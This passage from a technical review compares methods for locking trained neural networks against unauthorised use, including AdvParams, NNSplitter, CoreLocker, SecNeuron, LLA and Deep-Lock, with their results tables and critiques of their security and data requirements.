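*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same training recipe as M-LOCK with random labels, but derives the stamp from the user's hardware. It proposes a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response is unique to each chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences. In the paper's CIFAR-10 illustration, the stamp is a 3 × 3 pixel patch. Training gives extra weight to the unstamped images with wrong labels, so that the network doesn't learn to recognise objects without the stamp.

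Yang and colleagues then attacked their own lock. Existing tools for finding hidden triggers recovered at most 37% accuracy, because they look for a trigger that sends every image to the same class. A better attack searches for a pattern and a position that together make the model label images correctly, while keeping the pattern small. The attacker needs labelled images for this but doesn't change any of the weights. The results for ResNet-18 were:

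| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 94.23% | 99.06% | 56.27% |
| Basic lock, with the key | 94.13% | 98.55% | 53.03% |
| Basic lock, without the key | 6.02% | 9.40% | 5.76% |
| Basic lock, with the attacker's pattern | 94.26% | 97.62% | 14.10% |
| Hardened lock, with the key | 78.48% | 62.75% | 18.52% |
| Hardened lock, without the key | 14.34% | 14.64% | 12.18% |
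| Hardened lock, with the attacker's pattern | 14.18% | 14.24% | 12.86% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's pattern worked as well as the real key. This is the main weakness in the case for training-time locks. Even if the lock is spread through the whole network, the key is still a small patch that an attacker can find by trial and improvement. The attack experiments used labelled images from the test set, which could slightly inflate the recovered accuracy, although such a small pattern has limited capacity to store information about particular images.

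The hardened version adds random noise to the training images, a technique called randomised smoothing. To classify an image, the model runs on many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. This mathematically guarantees that no change to the image smaller than the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where σ is the noise level, p is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

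However, the guarantee also applies to the genuine key, which must change the image by at least R to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The guarantee therefore cannot rule out another pattern of that size that does the same. The attack failed on the hardened model, but this does not prove that no working substitute exists. Hardening also lowered authorised accuracy by about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on traffic signs, and on Tiny ImageNet the key raised accuracy by only about 6 points.

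The proposal needs at least as much data and training as M-LOCK, and it also needs hardware support. Each chip has its own fingerprint, so an owner following the proposal would have to train a separate model for each device. The hardened version must also run the network many times for every query.

### Keeping the chip and dropping the training

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who also attacked HPNN, lock finished language models without any training, though their method still needs a special chip. They chose this design partly because HPNN's sign flips worked poorly on large models. In their tests on four finished language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, such flips lowered performance only slightly in most settings.

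LLA locks one block of the language model. Inside the block, a layer produces a long list of intermediate values H, which the model then multiplies by a weight matrix W. The owner inserts a rotation R, which mixes some of the values together, and a secret shuffle K:

HW = HRK(KᵀRᵀW)

The equation holds because Rᵀ reverses R and Kᵀ reverses K. The owner multiplies out the part in brackets and publishes it as a single matrix. The user's chip performs the shuffle K. Without this shuffle, the model multiplies the values by the wrong weights and becomes unusable.

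The owner shuffles the values that matter most. Language models depend heavily on a few unusually large values, called outliers, and the owner can find the neurons that produce them by running randomly generated inputs through the model. The rotation spreads the influence of these neurons over all the shuffled positions. Without it, an attacker could recover most of the performance by putting only a few values back in place.

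In Wang and colleagues' terms, LLA needs no data access or additional training, but it does need hardware support. A chip manufacturer has to add a shuffling circuit and secure key storage to its AI accelerators. A 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the computation. Changing the key should also take little work, since the owner only has to recalculate one published matrix.

Li and colleagues tested LLA against attackers who can query a working device and adjust their guess at the key to match its outputs. These attackers returned at most 86% of the neurons to their correct positions when 256 were shuffled, and at most 38% when 8,192 were shuffled. When the team used sign flips instead of shuffling, the attack recovered the whole key for one model in several settings.

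Each attack on LLA was limited to two hours on one graphics card, but a thief might spend much longer on a valuable model. The team argues that the step-by-step attack that broke HPNN would fail because LLA's key bits depend on each other and sit in a layer wider than its input, but it reports no test of this. It acknowledges that a thief with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked block. The thief could keep the rest of the model, since the lock affects only that block.

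## Locking a finished model with some data

An owner who already has a trained network can lock it by changing a small number of its weights. Most weights hardly matter individually, but changing a few critical ones ruins the model. If a small set of examples is enough to find those few, the owner doesn't need another training run, and the key is only a short list of positions and values.

There is good evidence that changing a few weights can disable a network. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports the effects of reversing the signs of individual weights in trained networks. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, two reversals removed 99.8% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two reversals also reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B from 78% to 0%. The choice of weights matters a great deal,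 because for many networks even 100,000 reversals at random positions did not consistently lower accuracy.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a similar result for language models. Setting a few of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 3,663-fold. Its accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 60.65% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

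### AdvParams

AdvParams adapts a method for making adversarial examples, which looks for the few pixels that most affect a network's answer. Xue and colleagues look for the few weights that do so:

1. Draw 300 labelled images from the training set.
2. Choose some of the network's layers at random and start with one of them.
3. Run the 300 images through the network and calculate the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Stop if the loss is above a set threshold.
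4. Otherwise, calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight in the layer increases.
5. Shift the weight with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign, in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Go back to step 3. After a fixed number of shifts in one layer, move on to the next.

The key lists which weights were changed and by how much. An authorised user subtracts these changes to restore the original model.

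The size of each shift depends on the spread of weights in the layer:

η = θ × sign(∂L/∂w) × (max W − min W)

Here w is the chosen weight, ∂L/∂w is its gradient, W is the set of all weights in the layer and θ is 0.07, so each shift is 7% of the distance between the layer's smallest and largest weights. A small change η in a weight raises the loss by about η × ∂L/∂w. Since the shift is the same size for every weight in a layer, changing the one with the largest gradient should raise the loss the most. Ordinary training uses the same gradients but moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

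The algorithm also keeps altered weights away from the extremes of the layer's range so that they don't stand out. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. Each shift is then 0.07, and with the 5% margin that Xue and colleagues used on two of their three datasets, altered weights must stay between −0.45 and 0.45. Raising a weight of 0.42 by 0.07 would give 0.49, so the algorithm sets it to 0.45 and doesn't change it again. The key must record the actual change of 0.03, because subtracting 0.07 would not restore the original weight.

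Xue and colleagues set the loss threshold at 12 for two datasets and 15 for the third. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A loss of 12 on an image means that the network gives the correct label a probability of e⁻¹², about 6 in a million. The algorithm therefore continues until the network gives almost all the probability to wrong labels. With a threshold of 1, the locked models' accuracy was still between 61% and 69%, and it had stopped falling by a threshold of 12.

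These are the results for the three networks before any attempt at repair. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Dataset and network | Weights changed | Total weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, DenseNet | 23 | 329,677 | 91.01% | 10.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 47 | 850,864 | 92.02% | 10.86% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 48 | 23,398,080 | 94.85% | 6.94% |

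The first two locked networks are about as accurate as guessing. The 6.94% accuracy on traffic signs is above the 2.3% chance level for 43 equal classes, but the classes differ in size, so the actual chance level is somewhat higher.

Choosing layers at random is a weakness of the method. In the traffic-sign network, changing weights in the first layer alone cut accuracy to 12.64%, but changing them in any one of the other seven layers had almost no effect. An owner who left out the first layer might end up with a model that still worked. The owner can detect this by measuring the loss on the 300 images, and try again if it stays below the threshold.

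Locking the CIFAR-10 network took less than 1% as much computation as training it. The algorithm changed 14 layers with at most 18 shifts in each, so it calculated the gradient at most 252 times. Each calculation used 300 images, so the algorithm processed at most 75,600 images, compared with 10 million in the original training (200 passes through 50,000 images). The journal version by Xue and colleagues, published in July 2023, gives the same accuracy drops.

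The 300 images made up between 0.5% and 0.77% of the training sets. According to Xue and colleagues, the images could also come from another dataset with the same distribution, which would help an owner who no longer has the training data. But their experiments used training images, so they don't show how similar the other dataset has to be to the original.

### NNSplitter

Zhou and colleagues keep the key in a TEE with little memory, so they wanted it to be small. A key normally stores the position and original value of each altered weight. NNSplitter nearly halves the key's size by altering only weights whose original values were almost equal, so one stored value can approximate them all.

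The owner picks a constant c and a small tolerance ε. A weight w may change only if

|w − c| ≤ ε

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, c was −0.0012 and ε was 0.00008, so only weights between −0.00128 and −0.00112 qualified. To unlock the model, the device sets every altered weight to c, which is within 0.00008 of the weight's original value. For 300 altered weights, the key contains 300 positions and the single value c, or 301 numbers, instead of the 600 needed to store a separate value for each position. In the nine combinations of network and dataset that Zhou and colleagues tested, restoring the weights this way lowered accuracy by at most 0.01 points.

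Zhou and colleagues set c to the average of the layers' median weights, which is close to zero. The weights NNSplitter alters therefore contributed very little to the original model, and the damage comes from giving them large new values rather than from removing important weights. The protection depends mainly on keeping the positions of the altered weights secret, because a thief who found them could probably set those weights to zero and recover most of the accuracy without knowing c.

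To choose the positions and the new values, the owner runs a search:

1. A helper network, called the controller, picks one or more filters in each layer. A filter is a group of weights that together detect one feature, such as an edge. Only weights that are in these filters and close to c may change.
2. An optimiser adjusts those weights on the training data to make the model's answers as wrong as possible.
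3. The owner measures the altered model's accuracy on test data.
4. The controller receives a reward equal to minus that accuracy. Choices that did better than the recent average become more likely in the next round.
5. The owner repeats the process until the accuracy stops falling.

The optimiser in step 2 minimises

−L(f(x; W + ΔW), y) + λ‖ΔW‖₀

where x and y are the training images and their labels, W is the original weights and ΔW is the changes. Because of the minus sign, minimising the first term maximises the loss L. The second term counts the weights that change and charges a penalty λ for each one. A further constraint keeps every altered weight within 95% of the model's original minimum and maximum.

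The controller learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) because there is no gradient for calculating how accuracy would change if the owner picked a different filter.

The table gives four of the results. In the last column, the optimiser altered the same number of weights, but at random positions.

| Dataset and network | Weights changed | Total weights | Original accuracy | NNSplitter | Random positions |
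|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 275 | 11.17 million | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 876 | 28.15 million | 92.39% | 10.78% | 91.42% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | 835 | 2.24 million | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 96 | 0.28 million | 68.28% | 1.31% | 56.35% |

The locked ResNet-18 seems to give the same answer for every image, since its accuracy is exactly 10.00% and the CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes. The controller was rewarded for low accuracy on test data, so the locked accuracies may be slightly lower than they would be on new images, but this hardly matters when they are so close to chance.

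The last column shows that choosing the right positions matters more than choosing the right values. But the controller accounts for only part of the benefit. When Zhou and colleagues picked filters at random and kept the rest of the method, they had to alter between 26% and 125% more weights to reach chance accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they needed about 500 weights instead of 275. An owner with room for a slightly longer key could skip the controller and make the set-up much simpler.

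NNSplitter needs more from the owner than AdvParams does. Its algorithm takes both training and test data, and each round includes several passes of optimisation before the controller gets its reward. The CoreLocker paper still lists NNSplitter as needing no additional training. That is reasonable in one sense, because the owner can use a model that someone else trained normally, as Zhou and colleagues did with weights they found online, and the controller is a separate network.

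The optimiser in step 2 of NNSplitter is a harder case. Like fine-tuning, it changes the protected model's own weights by following gradients on training data, but it aims to make the model worse and keeps nearly all the weights fixed. AdvParams also follows gradients, but only for a few hundred single-weight shifts. Readers who want to avoid the time fine-tuning takes might reasonably ask how long NNSplitter's search takes before accepting the "no" in the table.

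### Separate keys for separate tasks

AdvParams and NNSplitter either unlock the whole model or leave it useless. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a small amount of data to let each user unlock only some of a language model's abilities. A hospital, for example, might get a model that can answer medical questions but can't write code. All users download the same encrypted file, and their keys determine which parts they can decrypt.

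SecNeuron encrypts individual neurons, meaning the weights leading into and out of each one. The developer first runs sample text for each task through the model and records how strongly each neuron responds. Let I(t, n) be the average strength of neuron n's response to task t, ignoring its sign. The neuron's score for that task is

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × max I(t′, n)

where the maximum is over all the other tasks t′. The second term lowers the score of neurons that also respond strongly to something else. With λ = 1, a neuron that averages 0.8 on code and 0.7 on medical text scores only 0.1 for code, while one that averages 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The second neuron is the better one to withhold from a user who shouldn't have code, because losing it does less harm to the medical answers.

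For each task, the developer selects neurons from the highest score downwards until their scores add up to a set share of the total. About 15% of the neurons are enough to disable a task. Neurons selected for two tasks get a separate key, which users of either task receive. Neurons that no task selected are also encrypted, with a key that every authorised user receives. The user's device decrypts the neurons it has keys for and removes the rest.

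The scoring requires sample text for every task, but no gradients or further training. By the 2024 table's criteria, SecNeuron would have a "yes" for data access, a "no" for additional training, and a "no" for hardware support, since a TEE is optional. The data is needed only to tell the tasks apart. A developer who wanted to keep unauthorised people out of the whole model could encrypt everything without using any data.

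Wang, Du and colleagues tested five tasks on Gemma-2-27b, a language model from Google. The figures show how often the model predicted the next piece of text correctly. (The maths task, despite its name, uses a collection of physics problems.)

| Forbidden tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99% | 63.03% | 81.99% | 86.35% | 60.08% |
| Health | 28.45% | 63.23% | 80.89% | 86.51% | 60.51% |
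| Health and code | 27.76% | 59.95% | 50.75% | 84.95% | 59.41% |
| Health and maths | 27.00% | 60.56% | 78.20% | 47.03% | 59.25% |
| Health, email and code | 21.64% | 29.44% | 36.73% | 82.69% | 55.95% |
| All five | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, SecNeuron keeps accuracy on forbidden tasks below 25% and lowers accuracy on permitted tasks by no more than 2%. The results in this table are worse. Leaving aside the last row, only one of the eight figures for forbidden tasks is below 25%, and the model still predicts code correctly half the time when health and code are forbidden. Accuracy on some permitted tasks falls by about 4 points. Wang, Du and colleagues used the same selection threshold for every task and expect better results from setting it separately for each one.

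A model that correctly predicts half of the next pieces of code can still be poor at writing programs, because some pieces are easy to guess and a program with frequent errors doesn't run. Wang, Du and colleagues argue that a model with around 35% accuracy can no longer write meaningful code, and give an example of Gemma failing to do so. Blocking the code task reduced accuracy on a collection of malicious code from 59% to 15%.

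The main practical advantage is that permissions are easy to change. For OPT-6.7b, an older language model from Meta, the initial encryption took 136.65 seconds. Changing which tasks a user could run then took 0.006 seconds and a 694-byte message, instead of resending the whole 6.4 GB model. The user's device needed another 45 to 167 seconds to decrypt the neurons. The initial encryption took only about a quarter of a second longer than ordinary encryption of the model, so that figure presumably excludes the time to score neurons.

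SecNeuron can't separate similar tasks, such as writing Python and writing Java. Each task also needs enough neurons of its own to be disabled separately. At about 15% per task, a model has room for at most six tasks. SecNeuron also doesn't stop two users with different permissions from pooling their keys and using both sets of tasks.

### How much data the search needs

Xue and colleagues varied the loss threshold, the layers and the number of altered weights, but not the number of images, so AdvParams may work with fewer than 300. The labels are probably the easiest requirement to drop, because the owner could label any suitable images with the working model, which is right more than 90% of the time on these datasets.

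The results for LymphNode, the lock that adds noise inside the network, give a better idea of the minimum amount of data needed. LymphNode also uses gradients to choose what to alter, but it picks whole channels (the outputs of filters) instead of single weights. Pei and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 500 on CIFAR-10. When the noise covered at least 60% of the channels, about 50 samples gave nearly the full effect.

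They also tested substitute data by preparing the noise on CIFAR-10 and using it against networks trained on two other image collections, then measured the gap between authorised and unauthorised accuracy. With noise in 60% of the channels, the gap was 82.89 points on CIFAR-10 and 70.66 on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size, but only 46.06 on STL-10, which has larger images. The locked network still correctly classified about half of the STL-10 images it had classified correctly before, so that lock would be of limited use. These results support Xue and colleagues' suggestion that other data can replace the training set, provided it is similar enough.

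Language models may need even less data, because ordinary unlabeled text can reveal their most important weights. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the values inside the network. Nine weight positions came up for every passage, and the full set of 58 stopped changing after about 100 passages. Each passage needed only one run through the model, and the search took minutes on one graphics card. LLA's search needs only random inputs, and when Li and colleagues chose neurons without that search, the lock had little effect.

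Galil and colleagues needed no input data to find their weights. The basic version of their method picks the largest weights in the first few layers, where errors spread through the rest of the network. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, reversing the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced its accuracy by 0.13%, but reversing the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. An owner could use such a reversal as a lock, but it would be a weak one. Reversing a weight's sign doesn't change its size, so anyone who knew the rule could find the same weight and reverse it again.

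Zhou and colleagues also tried a lock that needs no data. They reset a VGG-11 network's learned scales to 1 and its learned shifts to 0 (these are the values that passports control), which cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.39% to 13.77%. They preferred NNSplitter because it altered 876 values instead of 5,504 and was harder to repair by fine-tuning.

A lock on an image classifier doesn't necessarily need data, but data can make the key shorter and the altered weights harder to spot. The case for using at least some inputs is stronger for language models. When Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen by size alone from five further models, the removal had no measurable effect. Even removing well-chosen weights may leave some abilities intact, and checking only perplexity can miss this. In OLMo-7B, removing such weights raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, but the model still answered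 60.5% of the four-option science questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

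## Locking a finished model with no data or training

An owner without the training data can still use a lock that depends only on the weights. So can an owner, such as a hospital, that has the training scans but can't share them with whoever applies the lock.

In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out two further advantages. One base model can serve many customers, each with a different lock. The owner also avoids the risk that retraining will change the model's behaviour unnoticed.

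### Removing the largest weights

Developers often shrink a network by pruning it, which means deleting the weights that matter least. Some methods delete up to 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. CoreLocker does the opposite and deletes the weights that seem to matter most. For an image classifier, Wang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Add up the absolute values of the weights in each filter.
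2. Rank the filters by this sum.
3. Remove the highest-ranking filters, along with the weights in the next layer that act on their outputs.
4. Store everything removed, with its position, as the key.

The method leaves the first and last layers unchanged. It relies on the fact that filters with large weights usually produce large outputs, which later layers depend on.

For example, a layer might have four filters with three weights each. The last column shows each filter's output, after ReLU, for the input (1, −1, 1).

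| Filter | Weights | Sum of absolute values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose the next layer computes a "cat" score of B − A and a "dog" score of A + C. The scores are 2.0 and 0.4, so the network outputs "cat". When CoreLocker removes filter B, the scores become −0.4 and 0.4, and the output changes to "dog". The key contains B's three weights and the next layer's weight for B.

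The missing weights leave a block of zeros, so a thief can see where they were but doesn't know their values, whereas NNSplitter mainly keeps the positions secret.

Many networks have batch normalisation layers, which standardise each filter's output and then apply the learned scale γ and shift β that passports control. A large γ makes the filter's output large, so the owner can rank filters by γ, which is even quicker than adding up their weights.

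The table shows some of the results with 5% of the weights removed, using the sum of absolute values. The figures for random removal are averages of five trials.

| Dataset and network | Original accuracy | Random removal | CoreLocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-19 | 93.50% | 82.30% | 9.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 94.71% | 85.23% | 10.01% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 93.52% | 88.31% | 10.11% |
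| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 76.02% | 62.79% | 1.01% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 74.53% | 57.52% | 1.04% |

Ranking by γ worked equally well. The correct label was among the locked models' top three answers 30% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CIFAR-100, no better than chance, so their second and third choices didn't help a thief either.

Larger networks seem easier to lock. Wang and colleagues trained 80 fully connected networks to read handwritten digits and removed 0.002% of the weights from each. Most networks with more than nine hidden layers and more than 5,000 neurons per layer fell to about 10% accuracy, while smaller ones stayed much more accurate. This may be partly because a fixed percentage takes more weights from a larger network. Removing 0.002% takes about 76 weights from the smallest network tested and about 6,600 from one with ten hidden layers of 6,000 neurons.

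### What the mathematical bounds show

Wang and colleagues also derive bounds that they describe as strong guarantees. The bounds assume that the weights in each layer are drawn independently from the same sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one where extreme values are at least about as rare as in a normal distribution. Independence is doubtful in a trained network, because training adjusts the weights together.

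One theorem limits the variance of the network's outputs. Without the terms for added constants, the limit for M layers of N neurons is

‖x‖² × (L²N)ᴹ × σ₁² × σ₂² × … × σ_M²

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, L is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), and σ₁ to σ_M are the standard deviations of the weights in each layer. Removing the largest weights lowers these standard deviations.

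If the weights follow a normal distribution, deleting the largest 5% removes about 28% of their variance. Doing this in ten layers cuts the limit to about 4% of its original value, whereas deleting 5% at random leaves it at about 60%. This may help explain why the largest weights matter so much and why deep networks are easier to lock.

However, low variance doesn't imply low accuracy. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so dividing every score by 10 would reduce the variance 100-fold without changing any labels.

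Another theorem concerns a lower limit on the distance between the original and locked networks' outputs. It gives an upper bound on the probability that this limit exceeds a chosen value, but a guarantee that the lock works would require a lower bound on that probability.

The bounds only compare the original network with the locked one as released, so none of them covers an attacker who retrains the model. The evidence that CoreLocker works therefore comes from its experiments, including the fine-tuning tests discussed later.

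### Partial locks for trial versions

An owner may want to give away a weaker version of a model and sell the key to the full one. Wang and colleagues mention two online services, cutout.pro and together.ai, that already offer different levels of performance at different prices. CoreLocker can produce a weaker version by removing fewer weights. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Weights removed | ResNet-164 | DenseNet-40 | Vision transformer |
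|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 74.5% | 81.4% |
| 0.5% | 51.9% | 43.1% | 74.2% |
| 1% | 24.4% | 19.5% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Removing 1% of the weights makes the two convolutional networks nearly useless, but the transformer still gets most images right. Accuracy doesn't always fall as more weights are removed. ResNet-164 scored 32.0% with 0.75% removed and 32.2% with 0.8% removed.

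Wang and colleagues suggest that an owner could estimate the unknown constants from a few trial removals, then use the bounds to work out how much to remove for a given accuracy. But the bounds don't describe accuracy, and the owner would have to measure it in those trials anyway. It would be simpler to try several percentages and measure the accuracy at each.

### Updating only the key

AdaLoc uses the same ranking and also takes the top 5% of the weights as the key. To update a model, Wang and colleagues fine-tune only these weights on the new data. Customers then need the new key and, if the set of labels changes, presumably a new output layer.

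The experiments adapted networks trained on ImageNet to other image collections. In the table, "random 5%" means training the same share of weights, chosen at random.

| New dataset and network | Full fine-tuning | AdaLoc with the key | AdaLoc without the key | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 87.35% | 88.88% | 1.00% | 28.57% |
| Caltech-256, DenseNet-121 | 84.79% | 86.52% | 0.67% | 38.30% |
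| Flowers-102, ConvNeXt-V2 | 97.75% | 98.92% | 1.08% | 54.12% |

AdaLoc matched full fine-tuning less closely on language tasks, although the paper describes the two as fully comparable. On tweets, DeBERTa scored 74.5% with full fine-tuning and 66.2% with AdaLoc, and RoBERTa fell from 73.5% to 67.5%. On film reviews, the three language models lost between 1 and 2.1 points.

Making AdaLoc's lock takes no data, but each update takes labelled data for the new task and a training run. The owner would need both to update the model even without the lock, so AdaLoc requires no additional training as defined here. Its drawback is that it restricts which weights an update can change, which sometimes lowers accuracy.

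The ranking also gives every customer of the same model the same key. Wang and colleagues tested a looser rule that draws the 5% from the top 10% or 15%, which an owner could use to vary the keys. It lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.88% to 80.94% with the top 10% and 78.31% with the top 15%. Customers could also combine their locked copies to recover missing weights. With keys drawn at random from the top 10%, about half the weights missing from one copy would be present in another.

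### Adding noise that a patch switches off

Sutton and colleagues keep nearly all the network's weights and add a source of error, called a disruptor. The key is a small image patch that the user pastes into the corner of every picture. The basic version for convolutional networks works as follows:

1. Replace one filter with a detector, a filter with random weights. The experiments with detectors alone replaced the filter with the smallest weights, at the opposite end of CoreLocker's ranking.
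2. Search for a patch that makes the detector respond strongly. This search uses gradients but changes the patch, not the network.
3. Adjust the later layers so that they carry the detector's signal to the last layer.
4. Replace the constants b in the last layer with random values d, which act as the disruptor. Set the last layer's weights for the detector's signal to (b − d)/γ, where γ is now the strength of the signal that the patch produces.

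Without the patch, the signal is zero and the network adds d to its scores. With the patch, it adds d + γ(b − d)/γ, which equals b, so the scores are correct again.

For example, suppose a picture gets a "cat" score of 2 and a "dog" score of 1, and the original constants are both 0. The owner chooses d = (−3, 3), and the patch produces a signal of 6, so the weights for the signal are (0.5, −0.5). Without the patch, the scores are −1 and 4, and the network answers "dog". With the patch, the network adds 6 × (0.5, −0.5) = (3, −3), which returns the scores to 2 and 1.

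This lock would fail if ordinary pictures often set off the detector. Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens, which for a large filter is approximately

V / (n(Δ − m)²)

Here n is the number of weights in the detector, Δ is the response that counts as a detection, V is the total variance of the values entering the detector, and m is the length of their average vector. A 3 × 3 filter with 256 input channels has 2,304 weights, so if (Δ − m)² equals V, the limit is 1/2,304, or about 0.04%. The limit is low because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with any particular picture.

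The basic lock doesn't suit object detection, because a network may find a small object without using the corner that contains the patch. For object detection models, the lock uses a squeeze-and-excite block, a standard component that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels. This block spreads the patch detector's signal across the image, and the owner can add one to a network that lacks it.

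Sutton and colleagues tested locks on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two object detectors, SSDLite and Faster R-CNN. They repeated each test with 40 or 50 random detectors per layer. With the patch, performance was close to the original in all cases, though Faster R-CNN lost some because the patch didn't fully switch off the disruptor. A detector in a very early layer has too few weights to be reliable, while one in a late layer needs a patch so large that it can cover useful parts of the picture.

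However, the lock on the last layer looks easy to undo. Sutton and colleagues argue that a thief can't recover b without knowing γ, but the locked file contains both d and k = (b − d)/γ. Since b = d + γk, γ is the only missing number. A thief who finds the detector's weights in the last layer can try different values of γ until the model works. In the example, trying 6 gives the original constants, (−3, 3) + 6 × (0.5, −0.5) = (0, 0).

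Giving customers different locks could make this worse. Two customers who compared their copies would have two such equations for the same b, which would normally be enough to solve for it without any data. Sutton and colleagues present the single detector as the simplest case and recommend combining several detectors and disruptors and hiding them among the other weights. The lock's security probably depends on how well the owner does this.

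The basic lock in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* needs no training or validation data. Sutton and colleagues say this of their methods generally, but the paper's supplement describes a lock for vision transformers whose disruptor comes from a gradient search on labelled example images. A lock for an image generator also uses a gradient search, but it needs only random inputs and the second network from the generator's original training, which scores how real images look.

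### Scrambling the weights

Two older locks hide the original arrangement or values of the weights instead of removing a few or adding noise. In Deep-Lock, the owner derives a separate key for each weight from one master key, using part of the AES encryption standard. For each weight, the owner then does two things:

1. Compare the weight's bits with the bits of its key, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ.
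2. Replace the result using a fixed AES substitution table.

A one-byte weight might be 01010110 and its key 00000101. The first step gives 01010011, which the table turns into 11101101. An authorised device reverses the two steps. The table is public, so a thief can also reverse the substitution, and the secrecy comes entirely from the keys.

Alam and colleagues tested three small networks, the largest with 1.25 million weights. The networks kept their full accuracy with the correct master key but on average performed like random guessing when tested with 100 random wrong keys. The scheme can lock a network of any structure.

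Deep-Lock uses only the weights to lock a model, so like CoreLocker it needs no data, training or hardware support, if key storage doesn't count as hardware support. The same is true of ordinary file encryption, which many of the Android apps already used. Deep-Lock decrypts the weights for every query, which keeps an unlocked model from staying in memory but slowed the CIFAR-10 network noticeably. CoreLocker only has to restore about 5% of the weights. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about AdvParams and NNSplitter, which are quicker to decrypt because they alter few weights.

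In Chaotic Weights, Lin and colleagues treat a layer as a grid, with a row for each input channel and a column for each filter. They take an S × S square of this grid and move the small block of weights at position (x, y) to

(x + y, x + 2y)

where each coordinate wraps around when it reaches S. This rule is called Arnold's cat map. In a 5 × 5 square, for example, the block at (1, 1) moves to (2, 3). The owner applies the rule τ times, and the key records which layers the owner scrambled and the values of τ and S for each.

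This key is tiny. Scrambling doesn't change the weights' overall distribution, so a thief can't identify the scrambled layers by looking for unusual values. The device unscrambles each of these layers just before running it and scrambles it again afterwards. Unscrambling takes about 40 microseconds per layer.

Any one layer has few possible arrangements. When S is 512, the pattern repeats after 384 applications, so that size allows only 384 arrangements. The lock's strength must therefore come mainly from making an attacker guess the settings of many layers at once.

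Chaotic Weights needs no training, but its published method uses data. To choose S, Lin and colleagues try several values and measure the loss of accuracy on a subset of the validation images. They then choose the value that is quickest to unscramble among those that reduce accuracy enough. An owner without data could skip this search and use the largest possible square, but the lock would be slower and its effect would not be measured.

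### Data to build a lock and data to check it

"Data-free" can mean that the owner needs no data to build the lock, or none at any stage. Most of these schemes are data-free only in the first sense.

| Lock | Data to build it | Data to tune or check it |
|---|---|---|
| CoreLocker, full lock | None | Some inputs to confirm that it works |
| CoreLocker, trial version | None | Labelled data to reach a chosen accuracy |
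| AdaLoc | None | Some inputs to confirm that it works |
| Sutton and colleagues, convolutional networks | None | Sample images to test the detector |
| Sutton and colleagues, vision transformers | Labelled images | Sample images to test the detector |
| Deep-Lock | None | Little or none, since it scrambles every weight |
| Chaotic Weights | None for the scrambling itself | Validation images to choose S |

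Checking a detector can take a lot of data. One of Sutton and colleagues' theorems gives an upper bound on a particular detector's false-positive rate, using only the number of samples tested and the number that triggered it. If 2,000 independent samples produce no false positives, the theorem guarantees a rate below about 4.3%. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes roughly 46,000 samples. The samples don't need labels, and one picture can supply many of them because the detector scans every part of it.

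Checking a full lock takes much less data, and the data needs no labels. The owner can run the same pictures through the original and locked models and count how often they agree. With ten equally common classes, a useless model should agree with the original about 10% of the time. A hundred pictures would be enough to measure this rate to within about 6 percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a failed lock.

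A trial version needs a more precise measurement of accuracy. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within 2.5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 labelled pictures, five times as many as Xue and colleagues used to build an AdvParams lock. An owner who wants a trial version therefore gains little from CoreLocker's ability to lock a model without data.

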